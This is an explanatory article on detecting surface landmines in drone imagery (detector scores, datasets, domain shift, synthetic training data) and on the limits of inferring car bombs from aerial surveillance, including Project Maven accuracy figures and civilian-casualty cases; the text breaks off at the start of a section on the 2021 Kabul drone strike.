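If two boxes are each 12 pixels square and one is shifted sideways by two pixels, they share 120 pixels and together cover 168, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.71. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. If the software first converts each box's position in a tile to its position in the photograph, it can also remove duplicates from neighbouring tiles.

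To place a detection on a map, the software needs the drone's position, height and heading and the angle of its camera. If the camera points straight down and each pixel covers one centimetre of ground, a detection 1,000 pixels to the right of the image's centre lies 10 metres to the right of the drone. From a height of 35 metres, an unnoticed tilt of two degrees shifts the estimated position by about 1.2 metres, a long way for someone walking towards a mine. Some teams instead stitch their photographs into one map-like image and search that for mines.

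Researchers also use IoU to score detectors. In the most common score, mAP@50, a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. For each class, researchers lower the confidence threshold and plot precision against recall. The area under this curve is the average precision, and mAP@50 is its mean over all classes, from 0 to 1. Because mAP@50 combines results from every confidence threshold, a score of 0.9 does not mean that the detector finds 90% of the mines. Small errors in box position also lower the score more for small objects. If a mine is three pixels wide and three pixels high, a box of the right size that is one pixel too far to the side has an IoU of 0.5, the minimum to count as correct.

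### One-stage detectors and transformers

YOLO, a one-stage detector, lays a grid over the image and processes every cell in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN take longer because they first propose regions that might contain an object and then examine each one more closely.

Transformer detectors such as RF-DETR use attention, which calculates how relevant each part of the image is to every other part. They have a fixed number of slots, each of which outputs either one object or nothing. During training, the program matches each labelled mine to a single slot, so the detector learns to give one box per mine and needs no separate step to remove duplicates. YOLOv10 also works without that step, so the difference between the families is not strict.

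In their companion study to AMLID, *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025) trained four detectors on AMLID's images, each for 15 passes. RF-DETR scored 0.692, Faster R-CNN 0.676, YOLOv11 0.642 and RetinaNet, another one-stage detector, 0.502. RF-DETR took 12 hours to train and YOLOv11 took 41 minutes.

The type of mine affected scores more than the choice among the three best detectors. RF-DETR scored 0.909 on plastic anti-vehicle mines but only 0.466 on plastic anti-personnel mines, mainly because anti-personnel mines are much smaller.

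### Height and pixels

The number of pixels across a mine depends on the camera and the height. For a camera that points straight down,

pixels across the mine = w × N / (2 × h × tan(φ/2))

where w is the width of the mine, N is the number of pixels across the image, h is the height and φ is the camera's angle of view. AMLID's thermal camera has 336 pixels across 45 degrees. From 5 metres it sees a strip of ground 4.14 metres wide, so each pixel covers 1.23 centimetres and a 12-centimetre mine is 9.7 pixels wide. Doubling the height halves that number. The next table sets these widths beside the average mAP@50 of the YOLO detectors that Gallagher and colleagues trained:

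| Height | Width of a 12 cm mine in the thermal image | Anti-vehicle, plastic | Anti-vehicle, metal | Anti-personnel, plastic | Anti-personnel, metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 9.7 pixels | 0.891 | 0.865 | 0.447 | 0.400 |
| 10 m | 4.9 pixels | 0.723 | 0.543 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 15 m | 3.2 pixels | 0.591 | 0.430 | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| 20 m | 2.4 pixels | 0.496 | 0.405 | 0.071 | 0.043 |

The scores cover colour images and colour-thermal mixtures as well as thermal images, so the pixel widths explain only part of the decline. The formula doesn't work for the colour camera, which has 1,920 pixels across, because its 145-degree lens is too wide. At 20 metres, these detectors were close to useless for anti-personnel mines, even on a site they had trained on.

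### Blending colour and heat

A thermal image might show a mine that blends in with the ground in colour, so researchers often combine the two, which they call fusion. The two cameras sit side by side and have different lenses, so the software first aligns their images by matching features that appear in both. In AMLID it then mixes them pixel by pixel:

blended pixel = (1 − α) × colour pixel + α × thermal pixel

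The blend runs from the plain colour image at α = 0 to the thermal image at α = 1. AMLID contains 11 versions of every view, with α increasing in steps of 0.1. Its 12,078 images therefore show 1,098 different views, taken from four heights, in January and May, and at three times of day.

Blending thermal images with colour ones hardly helped. Averaged over the four types of mine, the best blend contained 10% thermal and scored 0.512, against 0.511 for colour alone and 0.145 for thermal alone. Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, later trained other detectors on the same images and found no gain. Those detectors' scores stayed nearly level from no thermal (0.794) to 30% thermal (0.786) and fell to 0.445 for thermal alone.

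This evidence covers mines lying in plain view in daylight. All the AMLID flights were between sunrise and sunset, so they cannot show how much a thermal camera helps in the dark, when a colour camera records little. An earlier comparison cited by Li and colleagues found that fusion helped most at night.

### Can artificial images replace real ones?

Real training images are scarce because collecting them takes inert munitions, safe ground and many hours of labelling. Artificial images come with exact labels because the program that draws the mine also sets its position. Harvey and LeBrun (2023), in *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance*, made a 3D model of the 9N235 cluster submunition from about 200 photographs of a disarmed one. They used it to render more than 10,000 training pictures with different lighting, dirt and damage. Their detector found 2,076 of 2,099 examples in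 photographs and video frames, and raised 63 false alarms. Only 44 of the examples came from social media, and the rest showed disarmed submunitions or 3D-printed replicas. Harvey and LeBrun warn that a detector trained on renders will look better than it is if the test images are renders too.

Li and colleagues asked how many of AMLID's real images they could replace. They rendered scenes with models of the same 21 mines and trained YOLOv11 and RF-DETR on different mixtures, always with 10,756 images in total. They tested every detector on the same 1,320 real images. The table gives the average precision for the two detectors together:

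| Training images | Anti-vehicle mines | Anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| All real | 0.928 | 0.483 |
| 30% rendered | 0.901 | 0.472 |
| 50% rendered | 0.905 | 0.468 |
| 70% rendered | 0.883 | 0.420 |
| All rendered | 0.506 | 0.069 |
| All real images plus all artificial ones (about 43,000) | 0.932 | 0.503 |

No mix of real and artificial images did better than the same number of real images alone. Replacing half of the real images with renders lowered performance only slightly, but models trained only on renders almost completely failed to detect anti-personnel mines. Adding all the artificial images to the real ones raised YOLOv11's overall score from 0.714 to 0.763 but lowered RF-DETR's from 0.731 to 0.698.

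Li and colleagues also used a second network to make the renders look more like real drone images, but this made them worse for training. When the restyled renders made up half of the training set, the score fell by 0.173 to 0.199, compared with at most 0.026 for plain renders.

Li and colleagues conclude that rendered images can replace up to half of a real training set with negligible loss. That probably overstates how much real data renders can replace. The 10,758 real images in AMLID's training set show only 978 views, each in 11 blends, and Li and colleagues drew images at random. If they treated the blends as separate images, a random half had only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaving out all 11 blends of a given view. Even the mixture with 70% renders would have kept at least one blend of about 98% of the real views. The renders may therefore have replaced mostly near-copies, which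 would also explain why the score collapsed only when no real images were left. A fairer test would remove all 11 blends of a view together.

### From Italy to the United States

Detectors often score well on images similar to those they were trained on. Agrawal-Chung (2024), in *Comparing Surface Landmine Object Detection Models on a New Drone Flyby Dataset*, reported mAP scores of 0.82 to 0.89 for four detectors on drone images, taken from a height of 10 metres, of two types of Russian mine. Those scores don't show how the detectors would do elsewhere. Tests on the AMLID dataset can't show this either, because its training and test images come from the same site in Kansas.

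The SULAND dataset was designed to test whether mine-detection software works in new places. It contains 33,771 colour images with 12,433 labelled appearances of two small anti-personnel mines, the PFM-1 ("butterfly") and the PMA-2 ("starfish"). All the mines are inert or replicas and lie on the surface. Most of the images show grass and gravel in Italy, in sun, cloud and shade. Another 4,436 come from the United States, with different terrain, vegetation, slopes, camera angles and distances. A ground robot took the pictures, so the exact scores may not carry over to drones.

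Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detector configurations from nine families on 22,756 of the Italian images. They tested each on 3,743 other Italian images and on all the American ones. These are six of the 35:

| Detector | Type | mAP@50, Italy | mAP@50, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, US | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | One-stage | 0.908 | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.397 | 0.459 | 401 |
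| YOLO11-L | One-stage | 0.906 | 0.529 | 0.843 | 0.430 | 0.537 | 294 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | Two-stage | 0.865 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.575 | 0.859 | 52 |
| D-FINE-L | Transformer | 0.777 | 0.569 | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.941 | 171 |
| RF-DETR-L | Transformer | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.675 | 0.883 | 22 |
| RT-DETR-X | Transformer | 0.788 | 0.187 | 0.702 | 0.184 | 0.540 | 110 |

All 35 detectors scored lower on the American images than on the Italian ones. YOLOv12-S had the best Italian score, 0.908, but its score fell by almost half on the American images. RF-DETR-L had the best American score, 0.799, but its recall was 0.675, so it missed about a third of the mines that a person could see in the images. A team that chose its detector by the Italian scores would have picked YOLOv12-S, which missed 60% of the American mines.

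The type of detector does not explain the ranking, since transformers came both first and last. RF-DETR-L may have benefited from building on DINOv2, a large network that had already learned general visual features from unlabelled photographs. But Faster R-CNN also performed well without DINOv2, and the experiment did not separate the possible causes. Size alone did not help either, since the largest version of YOLO11 did worse in the United States than the next largest.

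Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because Lekhak and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and a second run from a different random start would give somewhat different scores. *Diffuse the object, keep its label* (2026), which uses the same American images to test detectors trained on artificial pictures, trains each configuration five times for this reason. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.47 and 0.80.

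The recall figures depend on a threshold that Lekhak and colleagues chose using Italian images. With a lower threshold, the software would have found more of the American mines but raised more false alarms. The figures also count a mine separately in each video frame where it appears. A robot that misses a mine in one frame may detect it in the next, so the share of mines it never detects would be smaller than a third.

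Precision on the American images, however, is probably higher than it would be on a real survey, because about 81% of them contain a mine, compared with 27% of the Italian test images. Most photographs of a real minefield show no mine, and the software can raise a false alarm on any of these empty photographs.

### Wrong labels, wrong scores

SULAND_v2 is a corrected version of a 2024 dataset, and the corrections changed the results a great deal. In some of the original videos, the labels began well after a mine had come into view, and in others the boxes remained after it had gone. Many boxes were too large or in the wrong place. The American images also had the class numbers for butterfly and starfish mines swapped, so the scoring program counted a correctly identified butterfly mine as an error.

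Lekhak and colleagues relabelled every image by hand, and three reviewers voted on each change. The original Italian labels had a precision of 62.1% and a recall of 51.1% when measured against the new ones, so the original labellers had missed or misplaced almost half of the visible mines.

To see how much this mattered, Lekhak and colleagues trained five sizes of YOLOv8 on each version. With the old labels for both training and scoring, the average mAP@50 was 0.694 in Italy and 0.101 in the United States. Swapping the American class numbers back raised the American average to 0.350, with no change to the predictions. With the new labels for both training and scoring, the averages were 0.875 and 0.429. YOLOv8 therefore lost about half its score in the United States, rather than the 85% suggested by the old labels.

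Better training labels helped mostly in Italy, where the training images were taken. Scored against the new labels, detectors trained on the new labels averaged 0.875 on the Italian test images, compared with 0.604 for those trained on the old ones. On the American images, the average rose only from 0.384 to 0.429, since the corrected Italian labels contained no information about American terrain.

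### The Binghamton butterfly-mine studies

Researchers at Binghamton University in New York State, whose thermal flights found every PFM-1 in a small test minefield, have also trained detectors to find this mine in colour photographs. *Applying deep learning to automate UAV-based detection of scatterable landmines* (Baur, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that uses Faster R-CNN. According to Lekhak and colleagues, it was 99.3% accurate on test data that the researchers had only partly withheld from training and 71.5% accurate on data they had completely withheld, so its error rate was about 40 times as high on the new data. The detector also did worse when soil or plants covered part of a mine.

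The team then added more images, with more varied backgrounds, clutter and mine positions, and Steinberg reports that accuracy reached 92.0%. That would be a large improvement on 71.5% if the new test images were also completely withheld from training.

A later Binghamton study shows that testing on familiar images can overstate how many mines a detector will find. Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin (2026), in *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*, trained several versions of YOLOv11. On validation images, precision was 78–91% and recall was 76–88%. The researchers then collected a separate set of images, using an inert PFM-1 and 3D-printed replicas with matching paint. Precision hardly changed, at 74–80%, so the detectors were still usually right when they reported a mine. But recall fell to 14–24%, which means they missed at least three-quarters of the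 mines.

Pingel told R&D World that without a separate collection of test images, "it's easy to get numbers in the 80 or 90 percent range." If a detector missed mines on unfamiliar ground, an operator would find it hard to notice in the field, because the output would be the same as over safe ground. Hundreds of false alarms, by contrast, would make it obvious that the detector was not working.

Low recall matters less if the aim is only to find out whether an area is mined. Aircraft and rockets scatter PFM-1s in large numbers. If 20 lie in a field and the detector finds each with a probability of 14%, the chance that it finds at least one is about 95%, provided the misses are unrelated. Karwandyar and colleagues combine detections in a density map, which makes clusters stand out from lone false alarms. Binghamton University (2026) describes the method as a first pass to decide whether a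 place should count as a suspected hazardous area. The detections give very little indication of where in that area it is safe to step.

### Why scores fall

A domain shift is a difference between the conditions in which a network is trained and those in which it is used. A network learns whatever separates mines from background in its training images, which may not be what a person would look for. If every training mine is greener than the gravel around it, colour alone may be enough to tell them apart, and the network may learn little about shape. It may then miss a mine lying in grass.

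Some of these shortcuts come from how people collect the images. In several of SULAND's Italian videos, a marker or flag stands next to the PMA-2 mines or is attached to them. A network could learn that a white marker means a mine, but mines in an uncleared field have no markers.

Season and light can change the result even at one site with the same mines. In the AMLID images taken at noon in January, Gallagher and colleagues found scores of at least 0.855 at every height. At noon in May, the score was 0.950 from 5 metres but 0.455 from 20 metres. They suspect the score dropped because the mines and the warm ground had reached similar temperatures, though the vegetation had also changed.

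The camera's viewpoint affects detection because a mine that looks round from directly above looks like a thin ellipse from the side. Wear also affects it, since most training images show clean, intact objects, while a mine left outdoors for several winters may be faded, cracked or caked in mud.

The Binghamton result is harder to interpret because the test used printed plastic replicas, which may differ in gloss or surface texture from moulded mines, even under matching paint. If the detectors missed the replicas for that reason, they might find more real mines than the test suggests. But real mines in the field would also differ from the training mines in ways that freshly painted replicas do not.

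None of these experiments shows how much each cause contributes. In SULAND, the country, terrain, light, camera angle and appearance of the mines all changed together. Lekhak and colleagues suggest test sets that change one condition at a time.

### What narrows the gap

Training a detector on images from the conditions where it will be used helps most directly. Gallagher and colleagues trained YOLOv11 on AMLID's January images, on its May images and on both, and tested each version on equal numbers of images from each month. The versions scored 0.846, 0.924 and 0.965 respectively. Adding 1,738 January images to the 9,020 from May closed about half the gap between the May-only score and a perfect score of 1. These scores are useful only for comparison with each other, because Li and colleagues got just 0.714 from YOLOv11 on the same test images.

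Gallagher and Oughton therefore advise that detectors trained on AMLID may need further training for places with different soil or vegetation. A demining team could lay inert mines on safe ground near the area it plans to survey and photograph them in the same season, with the same drone and from the same height. It should keep the images from at least one separate flight out of training and use them to test the detector. Otherwise the test score will be too high, and the team won't know how many mines the detector misses.

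Photographing the same ground from several angles can also help, since a leaf that hides a mine from one angle may not hide it from another. If a detector has a 20% chance of finding a mine in any one photograph, and the mine appears in five, the chance of finding it at least once is 67%, as long as the failures are unrelated. If the detector fails because its training images didn't include that kind of soil, five photographs may be no better than one. Each extra photograph can also add false alarms.

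The third remedy is larger and more varied training sets, but a set with many images can still have little variety. AMLID's 12,078 images all show one site, and the 22,756 images used to train the SULAND detectors are frames from 34 sets of video, in which neighbouring frames differ very little. A few hundred photographs from each of 20 places would probably prepare a detector better for a new place.

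## Can a drone tell that a vehicle carries a bomb?

A car is much easier for a camera to detect than a mine. At 10 centimetres per pixel, a PMN mine fills about one pixel, while a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills about 810. But the explosive in a car bomb is hidden, so drone video can show only a vehicle's presence, type and movements. Someone must infer from indirect signs whether it carries a bomb, and all of these signs also have innocent causes.

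The strength of a sign depends on how much more often car bombs show it than other vehicles do:

likelihood ratio = share of car bombs with the sign / share of other vehicles with the sign

If 60% of car bombs and 20% of ordinary vans rode low on their springs (these numbers are invented), seeing a van ride low would triple the odds that it holds a bomb. The odds would still be tiny where car bombs are rare. A second sign multiplies the odds again only if it is independent of the first. A heavily loaded van rides low and pulls away slowly whatever it carries, so seeing both signs is little more informative than seeing one. For most of the signs below, nobody seems to have published how often either car bombs or ordinary vehicles show them.

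### Armoured lorries and ordinary cars

Visible armour is the sign of a car bomb that software can most directly learn to recognise. International Review's *An Analysis of the Islamic State's SVBIED Use in Raqqa*, a study of the 2017 battle for that Syrian city, separates "up-armoured" car bombs from "covert" ones, which are conventional vehicles with explosives hidden inside. Armed groups use covert and parked car bombs more in terrorist attacks than in set battles. Armoured car bombs became very common once ISIS was fighting for territory.

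Armour alone does not prove that a lorry carries a bomb, since armies and militias also weld plates onto lorries to protect the people inside. How strongly armour suggests a bomb depends on what the local forces use such lorries for.

International Review counts at least 125 car bombs that ISIS made for suicide attacks during the battle of Raqqa, of which the US-led coalition destroyed 84. Aircraft were constantly overhead, and the coalition may also have had good intelligence on where ISIS built the vehicles. These figures suggest that people can find many car bombs in a battle. However, they don't include harmless vehicles that the coalition hit by mistake, so they can't be used to work out how often it was right when it judged a vehicle to be a car bomb.

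ISIS also disguised some armoured vehicles as civilian ones, so the two are not always easy to tell apart. According to the Middle East Institute, a research centre in Washington, the group kept changing the armour and colour of its vehicles to suit local conditions, and shared advanced designs with its branches in Nigeria and the Philippines. A detector trained on lorries from one battle would therefore be subject to domain shift in the next, as mine detectors are when moved from Italy to the United States.

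Smaller alterations are weaker evidence because they can have innocent explanations. Windows may be tinted to keep out the sun, and fresh paint may cover a repair after a crash. If a car is unmodified, the evidence has to come from what it does, where it has been or a different kind of sensor.

### Load, movement and behaviour

A vehicle that sits low on its springs is probably carrying something heavy, though worn springs can make an empty car sit low too. Even a perfect measurement of its height would not show whether the load is a bomb, cement, a week's stock for a shop or a family of six with luggage. A drone looking straight down cannot see the gap between wheel and bodywork. A drone viewing the vehicle from the side can, but the analyst or the software also needs to know how high that model sits when empty.

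Movement is easier to observe from the air. A driver carrying a bomb may speed towards a checkpoint, ignore a signal to stop, circle a building or wait near a gate. Other drivers do these things because their brakes have failed, they are lost, they are taking someone to hospital or they have not understood the signal. American forces interpreted ordinary driving as a threat before the US strikes that killed civilians in Barisha in 2019 and Kabul in 2021.

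The best evidence on behaviour comes from soldiers at checkpoints and in convoys. General Stanley McChrystal, then the commander in Afghanistan, told troops in early 2010 that he knew of no case in more than nine months in which they had hurt someone in a checkpoint or convoy incident and the vehicle turned out to hold a suicide bomb or weapons. Many of the vehicles carried families. Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal*, which includes the transcript, cites a New York Times count of 30 Afghans killed and 80 wounded in convoy and checkpoint shootings since the previous summer.

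McChrystal also explained the mistakes. Drivers may not have known how soldiers expected them to behave, and some may have panicked when they heard a warning shot. The soldiers' response could therefore cause the behaviour that looked threatening.

The transcript gives no number of incidents, and McChrystal was speaking from memory. Troops may also have recorded confirmed suicide bombings as attacks and left them out of this category, which would make their judgement look worse than it was. Still, these soldiers stood close enough to shout at the driver. A drone crew can watch a car for much longer, but cannot speak to the driver and usually cannot see a frightened expression.

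### Known sites and backtracking

Leaving a workshop where a group builds bombs may be the strongest indirect sign that a car carries one, provided the information about the workshop is right. That information often comes from an informant or a captured document. In Raqqa, forces destroyed or discovered at least 24 places where ISIS made car bombs, according to International Review. Some were garages, and a car leaving a garage may belong to an ordinary customer, a neighbour or someone delivering parts.

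After a car bomb explodes, analysts can use wide-area video to trace where the car came from. An aircraft circles over a town and photographs all of it, often about once a second. If each pixel covers half a metre, a car is about nine pixels long and four wide, so analysts cannot read its number plate but can follow it from frame to frame. They find the car at the scene of the explosion and play the recording backwards from there.

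The US Air Force was already trying this with recordings of radar sweeps in 2006. An officer named Hinote said in *Recon Planes vs. I.E.D.s* (2006) that analysts might find the car involved and "backtrack it to a certain house", and credited the method with "a couple of good successes" against bomb-making cells. The US Army's Constant Hawk compared pictures of the same place taken at different times. Defense Industry Daily's *Walking Back the Cat* gives the example of a car that suddenly appears in a key area, which "may mean" a car bomb, though the car could also be there for an innocent reason.

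Backtracking goes wrong when the analyst loses the car. At one frame a second, a car doing 50 kilometres an hour moves 14 metres between pictures, about three car lengths. It may pass under trees or a bridge, or stop beside a similar car. If the analyst has a 98% chance of picking the right car at each doubtful point, the chance of still following it after 20 such points is 0.98²⁰, or 67%.

The most detailed public figures come from police work in Baltimore that did not involve searching for car bombs. In the summer of 2016, a Cessna made 64 flights over the city and took more than 758,000 pictures. It captured 42 traffic accidents, and police could identify the driver of the responsible vehicle in 35 of them (83%), according to Baltimore Fishbowl, a local news site. That is a good result for events whose time and place the police already knew.

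Most events never reach that stage. During a second Baltimore programme in 2020, the planes flew only by day. The city had 121 homicides between 1 May and 20 August, and only 17 of them happened during flight hours and within the planes' coverage, according to CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program*. RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small* (2021) found small increases in the rate at which police solved serious crimes, but drew no conclusion about whether the programme worked.

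At best, backtracking establishes where a car has been. The driver may have stopped at a house to visit a cousin on another floor, or somebody may have sold, borrowed or stolen the car since. The method also starts from a bomb that has already exploded. To prevent the next one, analysts have to treat vehicles that leave the same house as suspect, but most visitors have nothing to do with what one resident does there.

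### Vapour, lasers and X-rays

Some sensors respond to explosive molecules, which would be far better evidence than a low-riding chassis. Aydoğmuş, in *Deep learning-based modern approaches for the detection, classification and neutralization*, surveys the main types. Ion mobility spectrometry, the method behind many airport scanners, gives the molecules in an air sample an electric charge and measures how fast they drift through an electric field:

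v = K × E

Here v is the drift speed, E is the strength of the field and K is the ion's mobility, which depends on its size and shape. The instrument reports an explosive when it detects ions with the mobility expected of one, so a harmless substance whose ions have a similar mobility can cause a false alarm.

*Remote detection of explosives using Field Asymmetric Ion Mobility Spectrometer* (2020) describes a related instrument mounted on a small drone. The 3.3-kilogram system could fly for 15 minutes. Its developers tested it on several explosives, including TNT, in what they call an initial characterisation. Finding a bomb in a moving car would be much harder. TNT gives off so little vapour that even saturated air at room temperature contains only a few parts per billion of it. A drone would have to fly through air that had just passed the vehicle, while its own rotors stirred that air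 up.

Lasers work from further away. In Raman spectroscopy, a laser lights up a surface and an instrument measures small shifts in the colour of the scattered light, which depend on how the molecules vibrate. But on a closed car the beam mostly hits paint and glass, so the method can find only residue on the outside. A hyperspectral camera has the same limitation, since it records the spectrum of the paint.

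A correct chemical alarm proves that traces of a substance are present, but not that the vehicle carries a bomb. Quarry workers, soldiers, hunters and people who handle fireworks can leave such traces on a car. A vehicle that triggers no alarm may still carry a bomb, because the vapour may never have reached the sensor.

The closest published trial tested sensors for detecting home-made bombs on roads. The U.S. Army's *Researchers advance detection method for explosives* (2021) describes a seven-kilometre test track with 625 emplacements of explosive hazards, simulated clutter and calibration targets. Researchers tried airborne radar, laser scanners, colour and thermal cameras, and a radar that responds to electronic components. The Army's account mentions no car bombs and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The radar that responds to electronics would be of little use against a car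 bomb, because every modern car is full of electronics.

X-ray scanners at ports and checkpoints make a useful comparison because they do look inside. X-rays weaken as they pass through matter according to the Beer–Lambert law:

I = I₀ × e^(−μx)

I₀ is the intensity of the X-rays entering the material, I is the intensity leaving it, x is the material's thickness, and μ measures how strongly it absorbs X-rays. An operator can see the shapes and densities of the contents and compare them with the list of goods. Many explosives absorb X-rays much as food or plastic does, so a dense block in the image may be explosives or a crate of cheese.

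Even with X-ray images of cargo, people do not rely on the image alone. If an operator sees something suspicious, officers open the container and search it. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues, 2016) explains that cargo images are cluttered, and that the high energies needed to penetrate a container make it hard to tell materials apart. A 40-foot container holds about a thousand times the volume of a cabin bag. A drone cannot collect this kind of image from a distance. The usual scanner needs a source on one side of the vehicle and a detector on the other, and the signal of a one-sided scanner weakens quickly as it moves away.

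### How well does software recognise vehicles?

The best-known accuracy figures come from Project Maven and cover only visible objects. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported how often the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building during its first deployment, in December 2017. The Maven team had trained it on thousands of hours of video from the Middle East, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. Engineers updated the software six times in about eight days.

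Most later figures come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who published a book on Maven in 2026. The news aggregator Nordot repeats Bloomberg's comparison of the software with soldiers. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, gives results for two countries.

| Setting | Object | Software correct | People correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First days of use, 2017 | People, cars, types of building | about 60% | – | Government Executive |
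| Just over a week later | The same | about 80% | – | Government Executive |
| Various kinds of imagery | Tanks | about 60% | 84% | Nordot |
| Snow | Tanks | 30% | – | Nordot |
| Afghanistan | Not stated | 70% | – | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | Not stated | 30% | – | *Point, click, destroy* |

The 60% and 84% figures are for tanks, not for objects in general as some retellings have it. The 80% and 60% in the table are for different objects, places and images, so they do not show a decline.

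None of these reports defines "correct". *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, places the first deployment in Somalia and reports that the special forces were unimpressed and disconnected the software. It later proved more helpful, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. This could be true even if the software was 80% accurate by another measure. Suppose a video shows 100 objects and the software labels 80 of them correctly and 20 wrongly. If it also draws 65 boxes round bushes and rocks, only 80 of its 165 boxes are right, or 48%. An official may quote the 80% figure even though more than half of the boxes the operator sees are wrong.

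The software's failures in Ukraine in 2022 also came from how things looked. Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that software built for Afghanistan was not adapted to snow or tanks, and engineers retrained it overnight on pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. It also had trouble recognizing tanks that had lost their turrets. Of more than 1,500 algorithms, the Maven team kept about two dozen for Ukraine.

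Public figures for 2025 and 2026 are scarce. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its arrival in Ukraine, though the article does not give a precise date. This figure does not describe drones alone, because Maven also uses satellite images. Calculating Maven's precision would also require the number of real targets it detected.

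Manson also told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on board the autonomous drones that the US military is developing. In the summer of 2025, developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff software that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, an enormous object on a fairly plain background. Manson attributes much of the trouble to late software and the difficulty of fitting it to many kinds of drone, so the result is not a reliable measure of what recognition software can do.

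Software can also find things faster than people. Just before one planned American strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view, and Maven later found the man in the same video in under a second. Detectors have probably improved a good deal since most of these tests, which helps with finding and classifying vehicles but not with telling what is inside them.

### Few examples and doubtful labels

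There appears to be no public dataset of car bombs photographed from the air, and no published trial of software that recognises them. The public datasets label what a camera can see. *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026) labels tanks, drones, soldiers and people in 7,985 images. VEDAI, which Wang describes in *Multimodal Object Detection dataset*, has 3,640 objects in eight common vehicle classes. The *XWHEEL dataset for vehicle detection in the Global South from aerial imagery*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), sorts vehicles by wheels, size and whether they have a motor. DLR built it because most existing datasets show the global North, so detectors trained on them are less useful in countries with a different mix of vehicles. Many of the countries where car bombs are a serious threat are in the global South.

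Armed forces may hold better data in secret, but they would still be short of examples. Training one Maven algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and car bombs are rare even in wars where they are notorious. In the Raqqa figures, the coalition destroyed 84 car bombs, 26 appeared in ISIS's own media, and Syrian forces captured 15. These add up to exactly 125, so they seem to be separate groups. If so, specialists could search only the 15 captured vehicles, or 12%. To reach 10,000 images from 15 vehicles, a team would need 667 pictures of each, and most would be near-copies.

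Whether a destroyed vehicle is labelled a car bomb usually depends on indirect evidence. A second, larger explosion after a missile hits suggests that the vehicle held explosives, but fuel, gas cylinders or ordinary ammunition can also explode. If nobody can reach the wreck, the label may be based only on the judgement that led to the strike. Software trained on such labels learns to reproduce those judgements, including the mistaken ones.

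Wrong labels also distort testing. Suppose analysts label 100 destroyed vehicles as car bombs, but 30 were ordinary cars. A program that makes the same mistakes as the analysts gets a perfect score, while one that correctly picks out the 70 real bombs appears to miss 30. The test would rank the worse program first, and no one could tell from the scores.

The sample is also skewed, because forces tend to capture or destroy vehicles that someone has already recognised as car bombs. Conspicuous armoured lorries will therefore outnumber ordinary-looking cars in the records. The label "harmless" is uncertain too, because people apply it to unsearched cars that drove past without exploding. Most of those labels will be right, but developers cannot train a program to recognise hidden bombs using cars that they have mistakenly labelled harmless.

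*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) points out that artificial images are the usual answer to such shortages, especially in defence, where strict rules limit the sharing of real data. Results with these images have been mixed. Systematic, a defence software company, found that they helped most when a detector had very few real images. With 420 real images, adding artificial ones raised precision to 97% but cut recall to 48%.

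Rendered pictures could plausibly help software learn the shapes of armoured lorries. They cannot help with unmodified cars, because a bomb in the boot would not change the picture. A threat hidden in cargo would change an X-ray scan, so X-ray researchers can simulate its effect. Rogers and colleagues describe inserting an image of a threat into a scan of harmless cargo by multiplying the two, pixel by pixel. If the cargo lets through half of the X-rays at some point and the threat lets through 40%, the combined pixel shows 20%.

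A more capable system might combine drone video with other intelligence. According to Manson, the Maven Smart System takes in about 179 data feeds, including intercepted signals. An intercepted call about a bomb in a white van could be much better evidence than anything in the video. The call would then be the reason to suspect a bomb, and the drone would help find the van. It may find the wrong one, since the caller's description could fit dozens of vans in the same town.

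When a detector outputs "pickup truck, 0.94", the 0.94 is its confidence that the vehicle is a pickup truck and does not measure how likely the truck is to hold a bomb. If a display also shows a suspicion that the truck holds a bomb, it should list that suspicion separately, with its source and the innocent explanations that someone has checked. Otherwise a commander may see a high score beside "VBIED" and mistake the software's confidence about the vehicle for confidence about its contents.

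## What went wrong when civilian cars were taken for threats?

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The team that had followed the car all day believed it carried explosives meant for the city's airport. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer who worked for an American food charity, as Lambert (2021) reports in *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

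This mistake is unusually well documented. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had taken part in the strike. His full report is secret, but he briefed reporters and published a one-page summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). The New York Times later sued for US Central Command's earlier investigation and obtained 66 redacted pages, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

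### Eight hours over Kabul

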